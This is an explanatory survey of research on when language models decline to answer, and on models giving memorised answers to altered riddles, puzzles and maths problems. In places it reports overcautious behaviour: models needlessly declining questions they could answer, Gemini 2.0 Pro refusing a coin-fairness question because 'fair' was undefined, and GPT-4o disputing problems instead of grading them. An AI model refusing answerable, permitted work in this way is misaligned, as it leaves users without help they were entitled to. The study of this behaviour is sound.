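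In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared open models from four families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, before and after training on preferences, using intermediate versions published by their developers. On 500 multiple-choice questions, overconfidence (the average probability of the chosen option minus the share of correct answers) rose by 9 percentage points after this training, while accuracy hardly changed. But scaling all of a model's probabilities with a single adjustment removed most of the difference, and the model's ability to rank its right answers above its wrong ones stayed about the same.

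A model that assigns calibrated probabilities to the letters A to D may still not say "I'm not sure" when it is uncertain. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured actual uncertainty and expressed uncertainty separately in versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured actual uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times and checking how much its answers differed in meaning. A model that names five different cities is uncertain, even if it names each one firmly. They measured expressed uncertainty by having another model rate how much doubt the answers conveyed.

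For Llama, the two measures had a correlation of 0.59 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 0.38 on NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions. The correlation was only 0.05 on PopQA, which covers obscure subjects as well as famous ones, but that figure exaggerates the problem. Llama declined 43% of the PopQA questions, and if a model says "I don't know" every time it is asked the same question, its answers all mean the same thing, so it scores as certain on the first measure. Even so, many wrong answers combined high uncertainty with confident wording, which is the mismatch that would mislead a user.

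The researchers also traced at least part of this wording to a direction in the model's internal space. To find it, they averaged the model's internal numbers for questions it answered with a lot of doubt, then subtracted the average for questions it answered firmly. Pushing the numbers along this direction made the model's answers more hesitant, and pushing them the other way made its answers more assertive. A direction found with TriviaQA questions also worked on the other two sets. The degree of doubt in a model's words can therefore be changed, to some extent, separately from its actual uncertainty.

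Post-training appears to make some models readier than others to say "I don't know". On PopQA, Llama answered 24% of the questions correctly and Mistral 26%, but Llama declined 43% and Mistral only 15%. As a result, Mistral gave wrong answers to 58% of the questions and Llama to 34%. A difference in knowledge can't explain a gap that large. But both models declined far more often on PopQA than on TriviaQA, where Llama declined 5% and Mistral 2%, so their refusals were at least somewhat sensitive to how obscure the questions were.

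### What it costs to decline

The most widely used models differ in the same way. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of 2025. They then tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and declines if it finds the two answers inconsistent. The figures in the table below are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a point.

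| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with check | Wrong with check | Declined with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions without being asked to, while Gemini 3 Pro declined almost none, so "seldom" describes only some current models. When Opus was told never to decline, it got 46% right, 9 points more than before, so it probably could have correctly answered about a quarter of the questions it had declined.

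The check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% and its correct ones from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably accept that trade, but it lowers the model's score on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. If each error loses a point, the check raises the score from 0.05 to 0.28. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that grading can discourage a useful safeguard. The check also takes more computation, since the model must answer each question twice and the answers must be compared.

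Adjusting how much uncertainty a model expresses has a similar drawback. Ji and colleagues pushed each model to express more doubt when its actual uncertainty was high. For Llama, confident wrong answers fell from 32% to 22% on average across the three sets of questions, and refusals rose from 19% to 28%. Correct answers fell by about 2 percentage points, so roughly a quarter of the added refusals replaced answers that would have been right. For Mistral, the share was about one in seven. Some of the drop in confident wrong answers came from hedging answers that were still wrong, which helps only if the reader notices the hedge.

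Instructing a model to decline can also work. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested this on three older OpenAI models. It reports that with an instruction alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made up no answers on a 50-item test, but needlessly declined 10% of the items they could have answered. With so few items, the absence of made-up answers could easily be luck.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

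The proposal to state the deduction in the question works only if a model can adjust to it. The four leading models declined more often as the deduction rose, but not often enough. At deductions of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero when they answered without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

Moon tested the smaller open models more closely, with 500 short factual questions and two sets of instructions. The first stated the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording. The second added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the share of questions declined, averaged over twelve versions of the models.

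| Instructions | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a very large effect on how often the models declined to answer, while the threshold had almost none. A model that followed the rule should decline more often at a 90% threshold than at 50%, but without the line these models declined slightly less often. With the line, the rate had little room to rise above 93%. That doesn't fully explain the threshold's small effect, because four other models declined only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold added at most 3.4 percentage points.

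These results also count against a simple version of the missing-text argument. Even with no threshold, the extra line raised refusals from 4% to 54%, so the models could decline and often did once the instructions suggested it. But whether they declined did not depend reliably on how likely they were to be right. For instance, the final version of OLMo 3 declined about 97% of the questions with the line, although it answered roughly a third of them correctly when told never to decline.

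Moon then made the task easier by giving the models the probability that their answers were correct. Each prompt contained the model's own answer, that probability and the threshold, and the model had to choose whether to give the answer or decline. On Moon's measure, where 1 means applying the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average score was 0.04. The test is imperfect because some models gave as much weight to their own estimate as to the one in the prompt. But it suggests that even good information about uncertainty would not have been enough for these models to follow the rule.

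Moon's findings challenge stating a threshold as a quick fix more than they challenge the claim that grading rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues mainly propose thresholds for scoring models, hoping that developers will then build models that do well under them. Moon's models had at most 32 billion adjustable numbers, and the most detailed tests used those with 8 billion or fewer, whereas the leading models in the *Nature* paper did respond to the threshold. Moon also warns against judging success by how often a model declines to answer, since a high rate may mean only that the prompt mentioned the option.

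### Can training teach a model when to decline?

If a prompt isn't enough, developers could train a model to follow the threshold. Moon tried this with OLMo 3, using about 2,300 trivia questions. Moon trained it to answer only when its estimated chance of being right was above a threshold of either 50% or 90%, then tested it at these thresholds and at others it had not seen in training.

At a threshold of 50%, the model answered 31% of questions. At the more lenient threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more, it answered only 17%. At 75%, it answered 1% and declined nearly all the questions it had a high estimated chance of answering correctly. This caution largely disappeared when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, which raised the share it answered at 75% from 1% to more than 90%.

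Training on four thresholds instead of two worked better. The model then answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, so it declined more as the threshold rose, as it should. It still did no better at 75% than a model that declined everything, and the same short instruction still made it answer almost everything. The original two-threshold training gave another model, Qwen2.5, a positive score at 75%, but Moon ran that test only once. The results show that a model can learn to decline in one format without learning the rule behind it, though they don't show that such training must fail.

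Another approach is to take the decision away from the model. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its answer was correct. A program used questions with known answers to convert the probability of "yes" into an estimate of accuracy, and released the answer only if the estimate was above the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the program released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the line about abstaining, the models had answered only 7% of the questions, although 82% of those answers were right. The program scored higher overall because it withheld fewer correct answers.

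The conversion needs suitable questions to learn from. When Moon set it up with TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, the program released 29% of the answers at a threshold of 75%, and the models did worse than if they had declined every question. Setting it up with PopQA and using it on TriviaQA caused no such loss, because the program was then too cautious instead of too confident. A developer who tests only on well-known subjects could therefore trust a model's answers about obscure ones too much, where admitting ignorance matters most.

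## What happens when a well-known question is slightly changed?

A model that invents a birthday may have nothing to recall. Famous riddles raise the opposite problem, because the web repeats both the question and its answer many times. Here is one of them:

> A cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. How does he do it?

The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. Now change the last day:

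> A cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Monday. How does he do it?

This version has no trick. Three days after Friday is Monday, so the horse's name doesn't matter. A model that still answers "Friday is his horse" shows popular-answer bias, the tendency to respond to an altered question with the answer to the well-known original.

If memory of the original causes this mistake, then the more popular a riddle is, the better models should do on the original and the worse on the altered version. General weakness at reasoning would not produce this pattern, because a model that reasons poorly should do badly on both.

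### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a plain answer became correct. In one altered riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. In another, the question is how three girls with three umbrellas stayed dry on a rainy walk to school.

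They gave all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definite answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also tested 100 adults, who each answered three original riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit.

The models answered 84.9% of the originals correctly but only 50.7% of the altered versions. People got 50.5% of the originals right and 80.5% of the altered versions. This difference doesn't show in the overall averages, which were 68% for models and 66% for people.

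The table's last column gives the share of the original riddles that each model could finish almost word for word after seeing only the opening.

| | Original riddles right | Altered riddles right | Originals recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
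| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the originals but the lowest on the altered versions, 23 percentage points below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company. In the colour test, larger models overcame much of the skew in their training text, but here the changes affected the stronger model more. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a strong model, was an exception and lost only 10 points.

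Of the errors models made on altered riddles, 90.8% involved a trick or an unusual reading of the words. People's errors on the original riddles were more mixed, with 57.6% coming from taking the riddle literally.

The figure for models includes more than popular-answer bias. A model might produce a new trick answer, such as that the cowboy's horse is called Monday, and Fascendini and colleagues would count it the same way as the old answer. To show that memory of the original riddle was the cause, they needed to measure how well each model had memorized each riddle.

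### The same memory helps and hurts

The researchers gave each model the first 40% of the words of an original riddle and asked it to complete the rest word for word. They chose 40% because a shorter opening often fits several riddles, while a longer one may leave little to complete except a stock phrase such as "How is that possible?" All nine models could finish the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth", whose answer is an echo, but there were others that no model could finish.

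The researchers then estimated how recall affected a model's chance of answering correctly. They did this separately for the original and altered riddles, using a logistic regression. In simplified notation, it reads:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta m + u + v$$

- $p$ is the probability that the model answers correctly, so $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of a correct answer.
- $m$ is how closely the model reproduced the original riddle, measured in standard deviations.
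- $u$ and $v$ adjust for differences between models and between riddles, and $\alpha$ is the baseline.
- $\beta$ is the effect of recall. The odds ratio, $e^\beta$, is the factor by which the odds change when recall rises by one standard deviation.

For each standard deviation of additional recall, the odds ratio for solving a riddle was 1.43 on the original versions and 0.76 on the altered ones. For example, an increase of that size would raise a model's chance of solving an original riddle from 85% to about 89%, but lower its chance on an altered version from 50% to about 43%. This reversal, which popular-answer bias predicts, is the study's most important result.

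A drop of 7 points is much smaller than the 34-point gap between the two versions, so this measure of recall accounts for only part of the problem. The measure is also imperfect, because a model can know a riddle's answer without being able to recite the question. Qwen3.5 recited only one of the 30 riddles almost word for word but closely paraphrased many others.

A model that has memorized a riddle can still answer an altered version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the same share of the originals, but Gemini answered 86% of the altered versions correctly and Claude only 35%. The regression also can't prove that memorization causes the mistakes. Researchers could test this by training two models that differ only in whether their training text includes the riddles, then comparing them on the altered versions.

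### How fair are the altered riddles?

Some of the altered riddles are odd questions, since nobody would normally ask how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday. Asking suggests that something needs explaining, and Grice's maxims give a listener some reason to look for it. But the people in the study read the same questions and usually gave the plain answer.

Other items are hard to mark. One is a question about what belongs to you but is used by no one else. The answer key lists a toothbrush but includes a note that many things would fit. Another is an altered version of a joke in which the listener has to spell a sentence about a railway crossing without any Rs. The trick is to spell only the word "that". The altered version forbids Ts, and the official explanation is that "that" contains a T. This explanation still relies on the wordplay that the change was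 supposed to remove.

Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the intended answer to each question, but they also accepted other answers once they found them to be logically valid. The figures above use this more lenient marking, which even allows the answer that the cowboy's horse is called Sunday, as long as he leaves on the day Monday. The main result holds under both rules, but the lenient one raised people's score on the original riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%.

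Another weakness of the comparison with people is that the models had often memorised the riddles and the people mostly hadn't. Only 8 of 600 answers came from participants who already knew the riddle, and the researchers excluded those. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle many times might also answer "the horse" before noticing the change.

Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used a reasoning mode, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other eight models on their default settings. Their study also covers only riddles, where people expect a trick, so it can't show how often models make this mistake with other kinds of question.

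### Chameleons and football fans

In an earlier study, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 well-known logic and mathematics puzzles that left each with an obvious answer.

One of the originals concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, for the following reason:

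1. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2.
2. Lowering a number by 1 changes its remainder after division by 3 in the same way as raising it by 2. All three remainders therefore change together, and two counts that start with different remainders always have different remainders.
3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the counts for the other two colours would both be zero and would have the same remainder.
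4. The starting counts leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2. These are all different, so the chameleons can never all be the same colour.

The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. Gemini 1.5 Pro concluded that this was impossible, based on a muddled argument about remainders, which the altered puzzle doesn't require.

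A model could make such mistakes because it has trouble with the new puzzle itself or only because the puzzle resembles the old one. To find out which, Malek and colleagues retold 64 of the altered puzzles in new settings. The new version of the chameleon puzzle has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. As before, the two equal groups can pair off, leaving everyone supporting Chelsea.

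The new version requires the same reasoning but replaces the chameleons with football fans. A model that can't reason about pairs should fail on both versions, but a model that gives the old answer because the wording is familiar should do better with the football fans. The table shows the scores of eight models tested on both versions.

| Model | Original (97 puzzles) | Altered (97) | Original (64 puzzles) | Altered (64) | Retold (64) |
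|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 73% | 75% | 80% |

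Every model did worse on the 97 puzzles after the edits, even though the edits made the puzzles easier. The drop in score ranged from 13 points for o3 to 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model that was not included in the second test.

On the smaller set, all nine models, including one not in the table, did better on the retold puzzles than on the altered ones. They averaged 68% on the originals, 52% on the altered versions and 62% on the retold ones. Changing the story recovered about two thirds of the loss, which suggests that the models could often do the reasoning but that the familiar wording interfered.

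The true effect of the wording may be smaller than the 10-point gain. The people who wrote the altered puzzles had instructions to check that large models still got them wrong, and to try again if the models solved them. The researchers kept a retold version only if the model that had written it could also solve it. Selecting harder altered puzzles and easier retold ones might have produced some of the gain even if no model had remembered the originals.

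The scores on the 97 puzzles and the 64 puzzles also can't be compared directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 6 of the 97 originals wrong but about 18 of the 64, which would be impossible if both scores came from the same answers and grading.

### Old solutions in new answers

Malek and colleagues also had people read the solutions that eight of the models gave to the altered puzzles and look for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. This tests popular-answer bias more directly than checking only whether the model was right.

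Their combined counts show that about 82% of the wrong answers contained material from the original, and about 45% reproduced the original solution almost exactly. Some correct answers also contained such material, which a test that marks only the final answer would miss. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that the 47 chameleons could all become maroon, but it based this on showing that the remainders did not rule it out, and never mentioned the simple pairing.

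In another puzzle, four people with 20 kg of supplies need to cross a river in a boat that holds 100 kg. The altered version raises the limit to 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly added the weights to get 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit. But it then claimed that they couldn't all go at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg" and planned five crossings.

A lack of knowledge can't explain this mistake, since the model had written down everything it needed. The same is true of o1's answer to a puzzle about ducks. In the original, three ducks are in a line, and each is described by its position relative to the others. The altered version replaces the duck used as the reference point with a chicken, which changes the correct answer to five ducks. o1 kept the old answer of three by claiming that the chicken was really a duck nicknamed "Chicken".

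### The boat that only drifts

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to school problems in Chinese. Its benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of problems with images. In each pair, the altered version looks much like the original but requires a different method.

In one original question, a boat that moves at 15 km/h in still water sails downstream for 8 hours with a current of 3 km/h. How long does the return journey take? The boat travels downstream at 18 km/h and covers 144 km. It returns at 12 km/h, so the journey back takes 12 hours.

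In the altered version, the boat drifts downstream at the speed of the current and covers 24 km, so the return takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 still answered 12. It accounted for the change when the question contained both "floating" and "drifting", but not when the question contained only one of them.

Yan and colleagues tested 23 models on the text problems. They ran two of the models both with and without a reasoning mode, which gave 25 sets of results, and the table shows seven of these. For the results in the last column, they put a note before each problem guaranteeing that the problem contained no errors and telling the model to take it literally.

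| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 23% | 26% |
| o1 | 86% | 30% | 41% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86% | 25% | 31% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81% | 27% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 27% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 21% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 13% | 14% |

Scores fell by an average of 52 percentage points. Yan and colleagues describe losses that often exceed 60%, which is right if losses are measured relative to the original score. All 25 results lost more than 60% of their original score, but only five fell by more than 60 percentage points.

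### Is the model correcting a typo?

Some of these answers have a more charitable explanation. In another altered problem, two cars set off from different cities and drive away from each other, and the question is when they will meet. Anyone who asks this has probably made a mistake, so an assistant that works out when the cars would meet if they drove towards each other may be answering the question the user intended.

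Yan and colleagues added the note to test whether the models were correcting supposed typos. It reduced the average loss from 52 points to 47, so these corrections seem to account for only a small part of the loss. That assumes the models followed the note, which is uncertain. The note also made some models too strict about the original problems. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on these fell from 82% to 44%. When asked whether a game with coins was fair, it replied that the question could not be answered because nobody had defined "fair".

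Showing the model the original problem and its solution just before the altered version raised the average score on the altered problems by about 3 points, or 8 points when combined with the note. With both, o1's score rose from 30% to 49%, so it still got about half the altered problems wrong. Seeing the two versions together may have made the change easier to notice.

Models did worst on 32 text problems that the change made unsolvable, such as finding a ball of a different weight with an inaccurate balance. No model recognised more than 14% of them as unsolvable, and DeepSeek-R1 recognised only 3%. When given the note and an example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 recognised 58%, but DeepSeek-R1 recognised only 11%. These failures combine a bias toward popular answers with the reluctance to decline that models also show when they don't know a fact.

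Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark the answers, and it had trouble with the altered problems too. They gave it the correct solution to each problem, but unless they firmly told it not to question that solution, it would dispute the problem instead of marking the answer.

### Famous pictures

Many of the image problems use well-known optical illusions. One shows identical shaded diamonds that together seem to get darker from top to bottom. The original question asks whether the picture as a whole looks this way, and the correct answer is yes. The altered question asks whether each diamond gets darker from top to bottom, but each one actually gets darker from bottom to top.

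GPT-4.5, o1 and GPT-4o scored highest on the original image problems (87% to 91%) and lowest on the altered ones (15% to 19%). Yan and colleagues found that these models were much more likely than others to name the illusion in their answers. Recognising a famous picture helped with the usual question but seems to have drawn the models' attention away from the new one.

The text problems showed the opposite pattern. Models that did better on the originals also tended to do better on the altered versions, with a correlation of 0.72. This doesn't contradict the result for riddles, because a stronger model may both remember more famous problems and reason better, so comparing models mixes the two effects. The regression by Fascendini and colleagues separates them better, because it adjusts for the model and measures the effect of knowing a particular riddle.

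### How large is the effect?

The three studies rule out different explanations. Only Malek and colleagues tested whether the model can do the reasoning when the story is unfamiliar, which they did by retelling the puzzles. Only Yan and colleagues tested whether models were correcting typos. Only Fascendini and colleagues gave their questions to people, which matters because an altered question is good evidence of popular-answer bias only if it is easy for someone who doesn't know the original. Yan and colleagues call their problems elementary but publish no human scores to confirm it.

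The studies also chose their questions differently. Yan and colleagues selected original problems that leading models already answered well, and Malek and colleagues kept altered puzzles that models got wrong. Both choices make the gap larger. Fascendini and colleagues describe no such filter, so their gap of 34 points may be a fairer estimate for riddles, although it comes from only 30 pairs. These figures don't show how often models give a popular answer in everyday use, where most questions don't closely resemble a famous puzzle.

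A fourth study found the same pattern. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, October 2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants written for the study. The best models had near-perfect scores on the originals but did much worse on the variants, where people did better than they did. When a model gave an unexpected but logically valid answer, the researchers reworded the puzzle to exclude it, so the results are less open to the objection that altered questions are ambiguous.

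Newer models are very good at ordinary riddles. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on puzzles written by people. All but three of the 75 riddles used to compare them were solved by at least one model. But success on ordinary riddles is weak evidence that a model can handle altered ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered nearly 98% of Fascendini and colleagues' original riddles correctly and still got about two thirds of the altered versions wrong.

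## Why does the popular answer win, and does longer reasoning prevent it?

A model can process the word "Monday" in an altered version of the cowboy riddle and still answer that the horse is called Friday. Pretraining rewards predicting text well, and a small change to a famous question may just be a mistake by someone quoting it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a body of text contains 1,000 passages with a version of the cowboy riddle. In 990 of them, the answer is the horse. People misquote riddles, so in 2% of these passages (about 20), the writer mistakenly has the cowboy leave on Monday but still gives the horse as the answer. The other 10 passages are real variants with a plain answer, and in 5 of them he leaves on Monday.

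About 25 passages therefore use the Monday wording, and the horse is the answer in 20 of them. A model that matched this text would favour the horse by 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same result:

$$\frac{P(\text{horse} \mid q)}{P(\text{plain} \mid q)} = \frac{P(\text{horse})}{P(\text{plain})} \times \frac{P(q \mid \text{horse})}{P(q \mid \text{plain})} = \frac{990}{10} \times \frac{0.02}{0.50} \approx 4$$

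Here $q$ is the question in its altered wording, which is 25 times as common in the real variants as in passages about the horse. This is strong evidence for the plain answer, but the prior odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the horse outweigh it.

If the original were ten times as famous, there would be 9,900 passages about the horse and about 200 misquotations, but still only 5 variants with the Monday wording, so the odds would be 40 to 1 against the plain answer. The plain answer would come out ahead only if people misquoted the riddle less than once in every 2,000 passages. This fits the finding of Fascendini and colleagues that the better a model could recite a riddle, the worse it did on the altered version.

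Real models learn from more than these 25 passages. They can learn from calendars and timetables that Monday comes three days after Friday, and post-training may reward them for using that knowledge. The calculation explains why the popular answer starts with an advantage, but it doesn't predict whether a given model will give that answer.

### Codes that decode into the wrong sentence

McCoy, Yao and colleagues made a more general argument of this kind in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2024). They predicted that a model's accuracy would depend on how common the task, the input and the correct output are in internet text, even for tasks with exactly one right answer, where it shouldn't matter how common that answer is.

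Their reasoning also uses Bayes' rule. If a model matched every input to its correct output, it would give every wrong output a probability of zero, however common that output was. But a neural network only estimates these probabilities, so it gives some wrong outputs a small probability. The model then tends to favour whichever candidate is more common in text.

To test this, they used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of rot-13 messages when the hidden sentence was a likely one, taken from news articles, but only 13% when it was very unlikely.

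GPT-4 also had trouble with rarer tasks. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when each letter had been shifted by 13. A shift of 12 is no harder to decode, but it is less than a hundredth as common on the internet. With that shift, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent but has little to do with the message.

The very unlikely sentences were nonsense, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" People decoding by hand would probably find these harder too, because they couldn't use meaning to catch mistakes. McCoy and colleagues also used simple prompts, and they claimed only that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do the harder ones.

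A model can also get a rare task wrong without giving the popular answer. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it gave 457.6. The right answer is 490.2 and the Fahrenheit answer is 622.4, so GPT-4 did not just repeat the familiar result. Lack of practice with the rare version may explain this error better.

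### What changed with o1

OpenAI's o1 was one of the first widely available models trained to write out long reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of o1 some of the same tests.

The gap between common and rare tasks almost closed. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for the usual first letters. But it used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version, so it seems to have narrowed the gap by reasoning for longer.

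The gap returned on harder tests. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the hidden sentence was likely, but did worse on the shift of 12 when the sentence was unlikely.

o1 was still much more accurate when the answer was common. On the cipher test, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Both figures are much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is at least as large as the gap for GPT-4.

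McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons. Written reasoning is itself text, so the same bias towards common wording may affect each step. And if the model compares several lines of reasoning, it may select one that ends in a familiar-looking answer. But these tests can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they compare o1 with other models and OpenAI has not published exactly how it built o1.

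### The same model with reasoning on and off

Some models let users switch the reasoning mode on or off, which allows a more direct test. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered ten famous puzzles to make 80 questions with trivial answers. In one, a car arrives at a partly full garage with infinitely many spaces, and the question is what the attendant can do. The answer is to send the car to an empty space.

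They also added new conditions to 84 competition mathematics problems from AIME and MATH500. The table shows the share of correct answers from the four models they tested both ways.

| Model | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on | AIME, off | AIME, on | MATH500, off | MATH500, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% | 43% | 30% | 47% | 31% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% | 43% | 21% | 54% | 23% |
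| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% | 52% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% | 51% | 47% | 36% | 32% |

Reasoning mode did not clearly improve any of these scores. It greatly lowered the two Qwen models' scores and Claude's puzzle score. The other differences are small enough to be chance.

One question describes a pair of rabbits as permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial and treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile. That let it use the Fibonacci sequence, the solution to the well-known version of the puzzle.

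Both settings used a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison is between a fairly short worked answer and a much longer one. The results therefore don't show that writing out steps is harmful.

The mathematics scores are also somewhat suspect, because three of the six sample problems that Jang and colleagues print have faulty answers. One answer key lists −1 as a solution to an equation in which −1 would mean dividing by zero. Another gives a minimum of 1/36 where 1/84 is possible, and the third problem asks for a least value that doesn't exist. A model that reasoned carefully could therefore lose marks for a correct answer. The drop on the puzzles is better evidence because their answers are simpler.

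Yan and colleagues also tested two models on their altered school problems with and without reasoning mode, and found smaller effects. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 74% to 82% on the original problems, but only from 21% to 24% on the altered ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 3 points on the originals and lost 2 on the altered versions. Reasoning therefore helped more on the original problems, where the familiar method was correct.

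Some evidence suggests that reasoning does help. In the study with the chameleons, models built for reasoning, such as o3, generally had smaller drops in performance on altered puzzles than the others. But the study compared different models, so the advantage could have come from something else. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the leading models of 2026 with reasoning on and off, and the results above may not hold for them.

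### How a long answer drifts

Why would more reasoning make things worse? Jang and colleagues looked for the point at which the old solution entered the model's reasoning:

1. They split the reasoning into paragraphs.
2. They used a program to measure how similar each paragraph was to the solution of the original problem and to the solution of the altered one.
3. They calculated the share of paragraphs that were closer to the original.

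Accuracy hardly changed until this share reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In wrong answers, the share grew as the reasoning went on. This makes sense for a system that predicts text, since each paragraph becomes context for the next, so a few lines that resemble the famous solution make the rest of that solution more likely.

If so, stopping the reasoning early should help on the altered problems. Jang and colleagues tested this by cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and making the model answer immediately.

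| Limit on reasoning | Altered AIME problems | Original AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51% | 29% |
| 6,000 tokens | 40% | 50% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36% | 57% |
| No limit | 30% | 73% |

The shortest limit gave the best score on the altered problems and by far the worst on the originals. To benefit from it, a user would have to know in advance whether a problem had been altered, and would then have little need for the limit. The altered set has only 34 problems, so the exact figures are uncertain.

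o4-mini showed the opposite pattern. Its accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems rose from 27% at its lowest reasoning setting to 39% at its highest. The effect of longer reasoning seems to depend on the model and on whether the altered problem is still hard to solve.

The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the type of task. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests as their reasoning grew longer. The researchers had to design new tasks to find ones where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. On tasks where larger models were already known to do worse, longer reasoning mostly did not reduce accuracy, so making a model bigger and letting it reason for longer appear to cause different failures.

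### Arithmetic with new rules

Riddles are a messy test because people can argue about what the question means. Arithmetic with changed rules is a cleaner test because each problem has one correct answer under the new rule and a different, very familiar one under the old rule.

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, took sums from a set of school problems and applied one of nine changes. In one of them, every number has its digits reversed, including the result. The sum 123 + 10 then works like this:

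1. Reverse both numbers, which gives 321 and 01.
2. Add them to get 322.
3. Reverse the result to get 223. Under the ordinary rules, it would be 133.

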